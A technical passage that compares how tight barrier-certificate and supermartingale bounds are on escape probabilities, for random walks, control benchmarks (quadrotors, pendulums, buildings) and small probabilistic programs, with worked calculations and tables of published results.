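A larger a lowers the starting value but raises the amount added per step. Setting the bound's derivative to zero gives 0.25 − a = 0.1/0.75, so a = 0.1167. The starting value is then 0.0228, the amount added per step is 0.0128, and the bound is 0.151. The ratio is 13, only slightly better than the best published polynomial's 13.9.

Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, gives the same bound, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.75²), for the chance that the walk ends beyond 1. It uses only the mean and the variance. The flat-bottomed barrier likewise gives 0.151 for any independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, including noise that is usually zero and occasionally makes a large jump. Such noise can make escapes far more likely than normally distributed noise does, so a bound that covers both has to be loose for the normal case.

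A perfect search would replace the published degree-4 polynomial with the best possible one, lowering the bound from 0.1725 to 0.1625. Changing the template to the flat-bottomed curve lowers it further, to 0.151. The polynomials of degree 12 and 16 get no lower than 0.1614, possibly because Laurenti and Lahijanian kept the multipliers at degree 4. A neural network with two layers of 32 neurons can approximate the flat-bottomed curve closely, so most of the difference between its bound of 0.198 and 0.151 probably comes from training or checking rather than the template. All of these differences are small compared with the remaining gap to 0.0116.

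### Why no additive bound comes close

No choice of B can close the rest of the gap for the additive bound, because the bound's derivation doesn't require every run to last exactly N steps. It uses the fact that the expected value of B rises by at most β per step, and it works just as well if some runs stop early and others continue for longer, provided that they last N steps on average.

In the refrigerator example, the best barrier is 0 when the refrigerator is on target, 0.1 when it is slightly warm and 1 when it is too warm. From both safe states, the barrier rises by exactly 0.01 per hour in expectation. Suppose the owner can choose when to end the test, as long as she ends it only when the refrigerator is on target or the milk has spoiled, and the test lasts three hours on average. At the end, the barrier is 1 if the milk has spoiled and 0 if it hasn't. Its expected value has risen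 by 3 × 0.01, so the milk spoils with probability exactly 0.03. The additive bound of 0.03 is therefore exact for a test with this flexible end time, though the true risk over a fixed three hours is 0.02.

The general argument is as follows. Take any barrier B for the walk, with constants η and β, and any rule for stopping the walk that doesn't look into the future. Every run also ends when it escapes. If the average length of a run is at most N, the expected value of B at the end is at most η + βN, and the rest of the derivation goes through as before:

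escape probability under the stopping rule ≤ η + βN.

This holds for every barrier, whatever its template. Any stopping rule that takes at most 10 steps on average therefore gives a lower limit on every additive bound for this walk.

Even a crude stopping rule shows that every additive bound for this walk is at least 0.09, almost eight times the true probability. The rule starts the walk at 0.25, lets a randomly chosen 9 per cent of runs continue until they escape, and stops the others at once. Since x² rises by 0.01 per step on average, the average number of steps to escape is (E − 0.0625)/0.01, where E is the average of x² at the escape. A step that crosses the edge lands beyond it by at most 0.08 on average, and the average square of that excess is at most 0.01. E is therefore at most 1 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 1.17, so an escape takes at most 111 steps on average. Letting 9 per cent of runs continue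 that long uses fewer than 10 steps per run on average, and since all of them escape, the bound must be at least 0.09.

A better rule drops the runs that have become unpromising. Start at 0.25 again, and stop when the walk either escapes at 1 or falls back to a level a near the centre. If the walk moved continuously, as Brownian motion does, it would escape with probability

(0.25 − a) / (1 − a)

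and last an average of (0.25 − a) × 0.75 / 0.01 steps. Setting the average length to 10 gives a = 0.1167, and the escape probability is 0.151. These are the same level and the same value as for the flat-bottomed barrier. In the continuous approximation, then, 0.151 is the lowest additive bound that any function can give.

In this experiment, runs that fall back to 0.1167 take about 7 steps on average, and those that reach the edge take about 25. The additive bound lets the steps left unused by the first group offset the extra steps taken by the second. Under the real requirement, no run can last more than 10 steps, and most of the escapes take longer than that.

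The real walk moves in jumps, so it overshoots both levels. A standard correction, due to David Siegmund, shifts a boundary outwards by 0.5826 standard deviations of a step, or 0.058 for this walk. *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums* (2018) uses the same shift for a related problem. *On the Euler discretization error of Brownian motion about random times* (Dieker and Lagos, 2017) shows that the constant is the average overshoot, in standard deviations, when the barrier is far away. Shifting both levels and choosing *a* again so that the average length is 10 steps lowers the escape probability from 0.151 to about 0.13.

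Both figures are approximations. The second is less certain than it looks, because the correction assumes a distant barrier and the lower level is now less than one standard deviation from the start. For the original problem, with a fixed horizon of 10 steps, the correction gives 0.0106 instead of 0.0116, an error of about 9 per cent. An error of that size would hardly matter here, because the lowest possible additive bound would still be about 11 times the true escape probability. The cruder rule guarantees a factor of nearly 8 without approximation.

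The published degree-4 polynomial has a looseness ratio of 14.9. A factor of about 11 comes from the additive form itself, and the remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from the template and the search together. A more flexible template or a better solver could reduce only the second factor.

### Letting the certificate grow with time

The floor applies only to certificates that charge the same amount for every step. Xue (2024), in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, proves a bound for certificates that may grow by a fixed factor per step. In its simplest form, without an additional constant, the condition inside the safe set is

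E[B(next state)] ≤ gB(x), with g ≥ 1,

and the escape probability within N steps is at most g^N times the starting value of B. The proof multiplies B by g^(N−k) at step k. The product can't rise in expectation while the walk is inside the safe set, and it is at least 1 whenever an escape happens by step N.

For normal noise, a natural choice is the hyperbolic cosine, cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2, which is large at both edges and small in the middle. Let

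B(x) = cosh(λx) / cosh(λ)

for some positive λ. This function is positive everywhere and at least 1 outside the safe set. A step of normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 multiplies its expected value by exactly e^(0.005λ²), wherever the walk is. The escape probability within 10 steps is therefore at most

e^(0.05λ²) × cosh(0.25λ) / cosh(λ).

With λ = 7.5, the starting value is 3.337/904.0 = 0.00369. The growth over 10 steps is e^2.8125 = 16.65, so the bound is 0.0615. That is less than half the bound from the flat-bottomed barrier and well below the floor for additive bounds. The looseness ratio falls from 13 to 5.3.

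The improvement depends on the rule for counting time as well as the shape of the function. The same function would be useless under the additive rule, because its expected rise in one step is 0.325 at the edge, where B is 1, and the rule would add this amount to the bound ten times. The growth rule instead allows a rise proportional to B, which is only about 0.0012 in the first step from the starting point of 0.25.

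It also discounts late escapes, which the stopping rules exploited. When a run escapes exactly at the edge at step 25, B times the discount is g^(−15), or about 0.015. Such a run adds almost nothing to the expected value, so stopping some runs early to offset it no longer raises the floor.

The choice of λ matters, but it doesn't have to be precise. If we ignore the distant edge at −1, the bound is e^(0.05λ² − 0.75λ), which is lowest at λ = 0.75/0.1 = 7.5. Including that edge moves the best value to about 7.6, but the change doesn't visibly improve the bound. Setting λ to 4 gives a bound of 0.126, and setting it to 10 gives 0.083. Both values of λ are far from the best one, but their bounds are still tighter than the flat-bottomed barrier's.

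The remaining gap has two sources. Roughly half of the 0.0615 comes from walks that are still inside the safe set at step 10, many of them just short of the edge, where B is close to 1. The rest comes from walks that have escaped, each of which counts for more than 1. An escape at step 8 that lands exactly on the edge counts as 1.76, because the discount still allows for two steps of growth. Landing 0.06 beyond the edge multiplies the value by a further 1.57. No slack comes from an expected decrease, because the discounted value of B is constant in expectation.

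Allowing growth doesn't always help this much. Chen and colleagues prove a more general bound, with both a growth factor and a constant, and try several growth factors on their 20-step walk. The bound from their degree-4 polynomial improves from 0.21 without growth to 0.19 with a factor of 1/0.96, or about 4 per cent per step. A factor of 1/0.9 raises the bound to 0.249, and requiring B to shrink by about 2 per cent per step, apart from the constant, raises it to 0.5. On the same walk, the hyperbolic cosine with λ = 4.8 gives 0.184, only slightly better than their best polynomial. With the overshoot correction, the true escape probability is about 0.04, so both bounds are between four and five times too high.

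## Polynomial certificates on benchmark systems

The random walk has one dimension, so its certificates are simple enough to derive by hand. For a robot or a drone, a computer has to search for the certificate, usually by sum-of-squares (SOS) programming with a polynomial template.

### How a solver finds a polynomial barrier

A condition such as B(x) ≥ 0 has to hold at infinitely many states. SOS programming replaces it with a condition on a finite table of numbers. We can write any polynomial p of even degree as

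p(x) = zᵀQz,

where z lists the products of powers of the variables up to half the degree of p, and Q is a symmetric matrix. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, p is a sum of squares and can't be negative anywhere. For x² − 4x + 5, for example, z is (1, x) and Q has rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1). Both eigenvalues are positive, and the polynomial equals (x − 2)² + 1. The coefficients of p depend linearly on the entries of Q, so finding a suitable Q is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem.

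Most barrier conditions apply only to part of the state space. Let h₀, h_u and h_s be polynomials that are non-negative on the initial set, the unsafe set and the safe set respectively. The solver looks for a barrier B and multipliers m₀, m_u and m_s, all of them sums of squares, such that these three expressions are sums of squares too:

- η − B − m₀h₀
- B − 1 − m_u h_u
- B + β − E[B(next state)] − m_s h_s

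On the initial set, m₀h₀ is at least 0, so the first expression ensures that B ≤ η there. Elsewhere m₀h₀ can be negative, so B can exceed η. The other two expressions work the same way. If the dynamics are polynomial, so is the expected value, because the noise enters only through its averages, as when E[(x + v)²] became x² + 0.01 for the random walk. One semidefinite program can then minimise η + βN.

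The method's sum-of-squares condition is stricter than necessary, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. The standard example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y². It can't be negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least the cube root of their product, which is x²y², but it is not a sum of squares. Hilbert proved in 1888 that the two properties are guaranteed to coincide only for polynomials in one variable, polynomials of degree 2, and polynomials of degree 4 in two variables. In larger problems, the solver can therefore miss valid barriers. Multipliers of higher degree recover some of them but require more computation.

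The computation required grows quickly with degree and dimension. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)! / (n! d!) coefficients. In two dimensions, that is 15 coefficients at degree 4 and 703 at degree 36. In six dimensions, it is 210 at degree 4, 3,003 at degree 8 and 18,564 at degree 12. For the six-dimensional polynomial of degree 12, Q has 924 rows and more than 400,000 distinct entries.

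### Piecewise constant barriers

A simpler template avoids polynomials altogether. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, divide the safe set into cells and give the barrier a single value b_i on each cell i and the value 1 outside the safe set. (The journal *Automatica* published the paper in 2026.) The expected value after one step is then a weighted sum, and the condition for cell i becomes

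Σ b_j p_ij + p_iu ≤ b_i + β,

where p_ij is the probability of moving from cell i to cell j, and p_iu the probability of moving to an unsafe state. These probabilities vary within a cell, so the method uses the same ranges as an interval Markov chain and requires the condition to hold for every distribution within them.

This problem is nonlinear because it multiplies the unknown values b_j by the unknown probabilities p_ij. For fixed b, finding the worst distribution is a small linear program. Linear programming duality turns this inner maximisation into a minimisation with the same optimal value, whose variables can be added to the main problem. The result is a single linear program that finds the best barrier on the grid exactly. With K cells, it has 2K² + 2K variables, or about 1.6 million for 900 cells.

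Mazouz and colleagues therefore offer two faster methods. The first finds the best barrier for a single distribution per cell. It then uses the sorting rule described earlier for the refrigerator grid to find each cell's worst distribution, adds the ones that break the condition, and solves again. Repeating these steps reaches the exact optimum in finitely many rounds. The second method, gradient descent, needs less memory but may stop short of the optimum. Its bound is still valid because the software recalculates η and β for the final barrier.

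Piecewise constant barriers are a useful reference point because their bounds can be compared with those from both interval Markov chains and continuous barriers. An interval Markov chain on the same grid uses the same ranges, but its recursion lets the values change at every step instead of adding one constant β. Its upper bound can therefore never be higher than the piecewise constant bound, and the difference between them is the looseness caused by the additive form. Mazouz and colleagues prove that as the grid gets finer, the best piecewise constant bound becomes at least as tight as the best additive bound from any continuous barrier, including polynomials and neural networks. If a polynomial bound is much looser than the bound from a fine grid, the cause is the template or the search. On a coarse grid, the polynomial bound may be tighter.

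### A two-dimensional system, with and without obstacles

Mazouz and colleagues compared the templates on seven problems with two to eight dimensions, each over 10 steps. The simplest system halves its state at every step and adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each coordinate. The first coordinate starts between −0.8 and −0.6 and must stay between −1 and 0.5. The second starts between −0.2 and 0 and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Another version of this problem adds two square obstacles, each 0.04 wide.

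The paper gives no reference value for either version, but we can calculate one. The coordinates are independent and normally distributed at every step, so the normal distribution gives the probability of being in an unsafe place at each step. For the worst starting state, adding these probabilities over the 10 steps gives 0.00022 without obstacles and 0.0077 with them. The sum counts a run twice if it is unsafe at two steps, but this is too rare to matter here.

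| Safe set | Barrier | Certified safety probability | Escape bound | Looseness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | Polynomial, degree 4 or 8 | 0.582 | 0.418 | 1,900 |
| No obstacles | Polynomial, degree 30 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 100 |
| No obstacles | Polynomial, degree 36 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 36 |
| No obstacles | Neural network, 64 cells | 0.585 | 0.415 | 1,900 |
| No obstacles | Neural network, 2,500 cells | 0.976 | 0.024 | 110 |
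| No obstacles | Piecewise constant, 64 cells | 0.992 | 0.008 | 36 |
| No obstacles | Piecewise constant, 900 cells | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 5 |
| Two obstacles | Polynomial, degree 30 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 120 |
| Two obstacles | Neural network, 900 cells | 0.792 | 0.208 | 27 |
| Two obstacles | Neural network, 24,336 cells | 0.936 | 0.064 | 8 |
| Two obstacles | Piecewise constant, 900 cells | 0.494 | 0.506 | 66 |
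| Two obstacles | Piecewise constant, 24,336 cells | 0.938 | 0.062 | 8 |

The neural networks are the same size as the one for the random walk, and their training started from the same grids. Each network took about an hour or more. Without obstacles, the faster exact method computed the piecewise constant barrier on 64 cells in less than a tenth of a second. The polynomial of degree 36, which gives the same bound, took nearly eight minutes.

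The off-centre start is part of the reason the polynomials do poorly. The barrier has to reach 1 at −1 but should be low by −0.8, and it has to be low around 0, where the system spends most of its time. A low-degree polynomial is too smooth to drop far enough between −1 and −0.8. For example, x⁴ is still 0.41 at −0.8, whereas x³⁶ is 0.0003.

But smoothness doesn't explain why degree 8 gives the same bound as degree 4. A simple polynomial of degree 8 does much better:

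B = ((x₁ + 0.25) / 0.75)⁸ + (2x₂)⁸.

The polynomial certificate is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set. Its largest starting value is 0.084 and its largest expected rise is less than 0.004, so it certifies a safety probability of about 0.88 instead of 0.582.

The multipliers are a likely cause. In the expression η − B − m₀h₀, the term −B falls without limit far from the initial set, and only the multiplier term can compensate. If h₀ is quadratic and m₀ has degree 2, the multiplier term has degree 4, so B can have degree at most 4, even if the template allows more. Multipliers have degree 2 by default in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, the toolbox in which Mazouz and colleagues implement these methods. The runs at degree 30 and 36 presumably used a higher setting. The same constraint may have affected the random walk's polynomials, because their multipliers of degree 4 would limit B to degree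 6.

Obstacles make a good polynomial barrier harder to find. One obstacle, a square 0.04 wide, lies only 0.03 from the initial set. The barrier must be at least 1 on the obstacle and drop almost to 0 within that 0.03, in a safe set 1.5 wide. A polynomial of moderate degree can't form such a narrow peak, so raising it on the obstacle also raises it on the initial set. The best barrier the solver finds is therefore close to the constant function B = 1, which is a valid certificate for every system but shows only that the escape probability is at most 1. The barrier's starting value is 0.99 at degree 12 and still 0.87 at degree 30.

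A piecewise constant barrier can be 1 on the cells that touch an obstacle and low on the cells next to them. This works badly on a coarse grid, because counting every cell that touches an obstacle as unsafe effectively enlarges the obstacles. This helps explain why the neural network does better at 900 cells.

Even the finest grid seems to give a much looser bound than an additive barrier can achieve here. Let B(x) be the probability that a run starting at x becomes unsafe within two steps. The largest value of B over the starting states is 0.0075, nearly all of it the chance of hitting the nearby obstacle on the first step. The expected rise in B equals the probability of first becoming unsafe at the third step. That is at most 0.00014 from any safe state, because by then the system's state hardly depends on where it started. The additive bound is therefore about 0.009, close to the true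 0.0077 and far below the published 0.062.

The convergence result implies that a fine enough grid should give a value about as low. If the finest grid has 156 equal divisions in each direction, its cells less than double an obstacle's area, which seems too small an increase to explain the difference. The experiment may have differed from its printed description. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, 0.938 is a poor reference value for the version with obstacles, though it is still far from the polynomial's 0.075.

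### Pendulums, wheeled robots and quadrotors

The table gives the best certified safety probability for each of the other systems.

| System | Dimensions | Polynomial | Piecewise constant | Simulated safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.999 (degree 4) | 1.00 (120 cells) | Not given |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0 (degrees 2 and 4) | 0.998 (2,400 cells) | Not given |
| Quadrotor, no obstacles | 6 | 0.900 (degree 8) | 0.912 (46,656 cells) | Not given |
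| Quadrotor, two obstacles | 6 | 0 (degrees 4 and 8) | 0.900 (46,656 cells) | Not given |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 0 (degree 2) | 0.560 (128,000 cells) | About 0.95 |

Only the eight-dimensional quadrotor has an independent reference value, a simulated escape probability of 0.05. Its escape bound of 0.44 is about nine times that. For the other four problems, the table lists only bounds, which can show that a polynomial bound is looser than a grid bound but not how far either is from the true escape probability.

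The pendulum benchmark is a neural network model of a controlled pendulum. The pendulum starts almost exactly upright, in the middle of its safe set, which makes this an easy case for a smooth function. The neural barrier also certifies 0.999. Mazouz and colleagues ran neural barriers only on the two-dimensional system and the pendulum, because of memory limits and because the method could not handle controllers that switch between modes.

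For the unicycle, a wheeled robot with such a controller, nothing can be proved with polynomials of degree 2 or 4, and the computation for degree 6 runs out of memory. Mazouz and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs and conclude from the plotted paths that the robot is stable, but they don't report how many runs escaped. If none did, the earlier upper limit of 0.00003 on the escape probability would apply, but only to the starting states they sampled.

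The certified 0.998 needs checking too. In the appendix, the barrier's expected rise is 0.0021 per step, so over 10 steps it can certify a safety probability of at most 0.979. The paper also places the starting states in a small ball around y = −0.5, the edge of the safe set, so some of them would already be unsafe. At least some of these printed figures must be wrong.

The six-dimensional quadrotor without obstacles should suit SOS programming, because its dynamics are linear and its safe set is a box. The degree-8 polynomial reaches 0.900, close to the grid's 0.912, and both methods take more than two hours. At degree 12, the computation runs out of memory. With obstacles, the polynomials give no useful bound.

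The grid also scales poorly with dimension. In six dimensions, 46,656 cells give only six divisions per dimension. In eight dimensions, 65,536 cells give four and certify only 0.5, and nearly doubling the number of cells raises the certified value to just 0.56. At that resolution the ranges of the transition probabilities are very wide, so the coarse grid probably explains more of the ninefold gap to simulation than the additive form does.

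Results also change with the details of a benchmark. In *StochasticBarrier.jl*, the pendulum starts from a slightly different set, and a quadratic polynomial gives a better bound than the piecewise constant barrier on 120 cells (0.93 against 0.88). On 480 cells, the piecewise constant barrier is better (0.97 against 0.94). The bound for the unicycle, which starts near the origin, is only 0.65 with 1,800 cells.

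### Different programs, different bounds

Two programs can search the same template for the same system and return very different bounds. In *StochasticBarrier.jl*, Mazouz and colleagues compare the toolbox with PRoTECT, a Python program, and with the MATLAB program of Santoyo and colleagues. All three search for polynomial barriers with the same semidefinite solver, Mosek. The table shows the certified safety probabilities over 10 steps.

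| System | Degree | MATLAB program | PRoTECT | StochasticBarrier.jl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 2 dimensions | 4 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Linear system, 2 dimensions | 12 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two water tanks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two water tanks | 8 | 0 | Failed | 1.00 |
| Three heated rooms | 6 | Out of memory | Failed | 1.00 |
| Quadrotor, 6 dimensions | 4 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 1.00 |
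| Van der Pol oscillator | 8 | Not supported | Failed | 0 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 12 | Not supported | Failed | 1.00 |

When one program reports 0 and another reports 0.94 for the same system and degree, the difference comes from how they search for a certificate, not from the mathematics. The MATLAB program's zeros come from the constant function B = 1. The results probably differ because the programs describe the sets, choose the multipliers and scale the numbers sent to the solver in different ways. On the linear system at degree 8, the MATLAB program took 543 seconds, PRoTECT took 13 seconds and the new toolbox took 0.05 seconds.

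The new toolbox can also miss good barriers. Another of its test systems halves the state at each step, starts within 0.05 of zero in both coordinates, and must keep each coordinate between −1 and 0.5. The barrier 16(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) is at most 0.0002 at the start and rises by at most 0.0115 per step in expectation, so it certifies a safety probability of 0.88. The toolbox certifies 0.23 at degree 4 and 0.43 at degree 8, and reaches 0.88 only at degree 20. A grid of 64 cells certifies 0.99.

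A more serious problem is a bound that is too good. The Van der Pol oscillator may start anywhere from −5 to 5 in both coordinates and must stay between −6 and 6. If it starts at (5, 5), the printed equations take its second coordinate to

5 + 0.1 × (−5 − 24 × 5) = −7.5

in one step, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.02. The oscillator is almost certain to escape, so its worst-case safety probability is practically 0. The search at degree 8 certifies 0, which is correct, but the search at degree 12 certifies 1.00.

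The three-room model has the same problem. The rooms start between 18 and 19 degrees and must stay above 17. The printed equations include no heater, and outside air at 10 degrees removes 4 per cent of the temperature difference at each step. Rooms that start at 18 degrees cool to 16.8 degrees in four steps, yet the toolbox certifies a safety probability of 1.00 over 10 steps.

Misprints could be the cause. The paper gives the heat loss coefficient of another benchmark, a thermostat, as 0.6, where a competition report on a very similar model has 0.06. Rounding is another possible cause, because a semidefinite solver satisfies its constraints only up to a small tolerance. At the edge of the oscillator's safe set, x¹² is about two billion, so a tiny error in a coefficient can invalidate the barrier. A polynomial from a solver needs a separate check, ideally in exact arithmetic, before it counts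 as a proof. Simulating a few runs from the corners of the initial set would have revealed the problem in both of these cases.

### The ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition between verification tools, is the obvious source of independent comparisons and has had a category for stochastic models since 2018. In the category's first report, *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, Abate, Blom and colleagues (2018) presented five benchmarks and six tools or methods. They chose barrier certificates for one benchmark, a driverless lawn mower, and had to rewrite its equations as polynomials first. Five years later, the *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* still focused mainly on collecting minimal benchmarks that all the tools could run.

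The stochastic models category had no competition in 2024. The 2026 proceedings, EasyChair's *ARCH26*, contain no report on stochastic models, so the latest is *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025). StochasticBarrier.jl took part in a different category in 2026, as *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

The 2025 edition introduced PRoTECT alongside several tools that compute probabilities on grids. Some benchmarks have results from both kinds of tool, but the results are usually for different problems that share a name.

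| Benchmark | PRoTECT | Grid tool | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 0.95 | 0.9998 from the best cell, 0.34 on average (IntervalMDP.jl) | PRoTECT gives no drug; the grid tool chooses the dose |
| Building, 4 dimensions | 0.999 | 0.08 from the best cell (IntervalMDP.jl) | Different safe sets and horizons; only the grid tool controls the heating |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.80 | 0.47 from the best cell (IntervalMDP.jl) | Only the grid tool applies control |
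| Building, 1 room | 0.999 | About 0.99 (AMYTISS) | Same model and safe set |

PRoTECT's figures are for the worst starting state, so neither the best cell nor an average over cells is a fair comparison. The grids are also coarse. The upper and lower limits on the safety probability differ on average by 0.66 for the anaesthesia benchmark and 0.64 for the oscillator, so they would be poor reference values even if the problems matched.

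The one-room building is the closest to a direct comparison, but it is too safe to be informative. The room starts at about 20 degrees and must stay between 17 and 23. Reaching 23 from 20 in one step would take a random shock about 30 times the average, which has a probability of around 10⁻¹³. PRoTECT's escape bound of 0.001 and AMYTISS's figure of about 0.01 are both far above any plausible true value. Abate and colleagues set PRoTECT's target confidence as high as possible in each case, but a confidence of 0.999 still doesn't show how far the risk is below 0.001.

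Some of the printed set-ups also raise doubts about the bounds. In the integrator chain, a simple model of a moving object, each of the three coordinates may start anywhere from −10 to 10 and must stay within 10.1 of zero. If all three start at 10, the first reaches about 11 after one step, which is outside the limit, yet PRoTECT's reported safety probability is 0.75. In the four-dimensional building model, the printed initial set lies outside the printed state space.

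The same report shows that tools can be compared closely when they are all applied to the same problem. In one benchmark, the tools compute the probability that a sewage facility overflows during heavy rain. For the largest buffer tank, one analytical method and four simulation methods, run in 2021 and 2025, give estimates between 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. Another tool, ProbReach, gives an upper limit of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷, which conflicts with the analytical result of 9.73 × 10⁻⁷ by about 6 per cent. None of these tools uses a supermartingale certificate.

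## Probabilistic programs with known answers

A probabilistic program draws random numbers as it runs. An escape is a run that reaches a forbidden state, such as a failed assertion. Many test programs are simple random walks whose escape probability can be found with a formula or a short calculation, so they provide the exact reference values that most control benchmarks lack. They usually have no time limit, in which case the certificate needs no per-step allowance β.

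### Two kinds of repulsing supermartingale

In *Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs*, Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues (2018) compare two kinds of certificate. One, the non-negative repulsing supermartingale, is the basic certificate for an unlimited horizon under another name. They extend it to programs in which an adversary makes some of the choices, so the condition on the expected value must hold for the adversary's worst choice.

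The older kind comes from *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016). It is a function η that may be negative. It starts at −d, below zero, and is at least 0 on forbidden states. Until the run ends, it falls by at least ε per step on average and never changes by more than κ in one step. To escape at step n, a run must therefore climb by d while the average falls by nε. Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a process with bounded steps can stray from its average, puts the probability of this at no more than

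exp(−(d + nε)² / (2n(κ + ε)²)).

Adding up a slightly simpler version of this limit, over every step n at which an escape is possible, gives the bound

exp(−εd/(κ + ε)²) × γ^⌈d/κ⌉ / (1 − γ), where γ = exp(−ε²/(2(κ + ε)²)).

The sum can exceed 1. Even then, the theorem guarantees that the escape probability is below 1, but it doesn't say by how much.

### Four programs with exact answers

Takisaka and colleagues searched for linear certificates of both kinds on four small programs and worked out the true probabilities by hand.

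| Program | True probability | Non-negative kind | Older kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk between 0 and 10, starting at 5 | 0.116 | 0.505 | Only "below 1" |
| Random countdown, then a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | No certificate |
| Random number, repeatedly doubled or halved | 0.2 | 0.5 | No certificate |
| Walk with no upper limit, starting at 1 | 0.333 | No useful bound | Only "below 1" |

In the countdown program, the constant 0.5 is a valid certificate until the coin lands, so the bound is exact. The older kind of certificate fails because η has to fall at every tick, so it would need to start higher for a longer countdown. The countdown has no maximum length, so the jump to that starting value would break the limit on changes in η.

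The third program picks a number x between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it with probability 0.25 or halves it with probability 0.75 until it reaches 1. The certificate B(x) = x falls by an eighth of its value per step on average, and its average starting value gives a bound of 0.5 on the probability of reaching 1. The quadratic certificate 0.6x + 0.4x² is also valid and lowers the bound to 0.433.

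In the last program, the walk moves up with probability 0.75 and down with probability 0.25, and escapes at 0. A linear bound must be a constant of at least 1, because a line that slopes down eventually becomes negative and one that slopes up rises on average with the walk. Polynomials of higher degree also fail, because any non-constant polynomial that stays non-negative must eventually rise. But the exponential 3^(−x) is valid and gives exactly 1/3.

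### The first walk by hand

The first row is easier to follow if we flip the walk vertically. It then starts at 5, moves up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6, and escapes if it reaches 10 before 0. The line x/10 falls by 0.02 per step on average, so it is a valid certificate and bounds the escape probability by 0.5. No other line gives a tighter bound, because a line's value at 5 is the average of its values at 0 and 10, which must be at least 0 and at least 1, respectively.

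For an exponential certificate, we need a growth rate that balances the two moves. With 1.5^(x−10), the average factor per step is

0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 / 1.5 = 1,

so the certificate is constant in expectation. It gives 1.5^(−5), or 0.132, only 13 per cent above the true 0.116. The excess comes from runs that end at 0, where the certificate is still worth 0.017.

If the walk starts at 50 and the limit moves to 100, the best linear bound is still 0.5, but the true probability is about 1.6 in a billion, so the looseness ratio is about 320 million. Doubling the distances again would roughly square the true probability and leave the bound at 0.5. Changing the odds can also make the bound much looser. An appendix to the paper gives the walk's probabilities as 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. With those probabilities, the true value for the short walk would be 0.000017, and the best linear bound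 would still be 0.5.

Raising the polynomial degree tightens the bound, but only by a limited amount. Suppose a polynomial certificate has the value s at the middle of a long walk. A run from the middle almost certainly visits every lower position before it can reach the limit, so the certificate can't be noticeably above s anywhere in the lower half. By a classical result of Chebyshev, a polynomial that stays between 0 and s for half the interval can reach at most 2s at the far end if it is linear, 9s if it is quadratic and 289s if it has degree 4. Since the certificate has to reach 1 there, degree 4 can't give a bound much below 1/289, or 0.0035, however long the walk. The true probability keeps falling towards zero as the walk gets longer, so the looseness ratio is unbounded for any fixed polynomial degree.

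### A queue where a higher degree didn't help

Takisaka and colleagues also tried polynomial supermartingales on a queue that starts with two packets. In each round 0, 1 or 2 new packets arrive, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and an adversary chooses how to process them. The researchers bounded the probability that the queue empties before it holds more than 10 packets. The quadratic search gave 0.6552 and the cubic search 0.6555, each after about nine minutes.

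The paper doesn't explain why the cubic bound is no better than the quadratic one. A cubic search includes every quadratic, so the best cubic bound can't be higher than the best quadratic bound, and the solver must have failed to find it. For the program as printed, the cubic ((13 − x)/13)³ is valid and gives 0.606. This is still far above the true probability of emptying the queue, which is about 0.139 under the adversary's best strategy. The exponential 0.374^x proves a bound of 0.140.

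### Searching for exponentials automatically

In *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) automate the search for certificates of the form exp(a·x + b), where x lists the program's variables. Their method handles only programs with linear updates and tests. Dividing the supermartingale condition by the certificate's current value leaves a sum of exponentials that must not exceed 1. This condition is convex in the unknowns a and b, but it must hold at infinitely many states. Wang and colleagues reduce it to finitely many conditions by checking the corners of each region and requiring that no exponent grows in any direction where the region is unbounded. A convex solver then finds the best exponential, up to a chosen tolerance. The search took less than two seconds on every upper-bound benchmark.

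The paper's second method starts with a linear certificate η of the older kind. If Δ is the width of the range within which η changes in one step, then exp(8εη/Δ²) is a valid non-negative certificate. The proof uses Hoeffding's lemma, which limits the average exponential of a bounded random quantity, so it avoids summing over possible escape times. The table gives the results of applying all these methods by hand to the short and long walks.

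| Method | Start 5, limit 10 | Start 50, limit 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.116 | 1.57 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Best linear certificate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older kind, Azuma's inequality | Above 1 | 0.035 |
| Hoeffding's lemma | 0.135 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Exponential with base 1.5 | 0.132 | 1.57 × 10⁻⁹ |

The older kind is useless on the short walk but beats the line on the long one, because its bound falls exponentially with distance.

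Wang and colleagues compare their results with earlier bounds, not with exact probabilities. But we can calculate the exact values for several of their programs from the printed code. The last column gives the looseness ratio of the best exponential bound.

| Program | Exact value | Earlier bound | Hoeffding method | Best exponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from 10 exceeds 1,000 | 7.8 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ | 1.0 |
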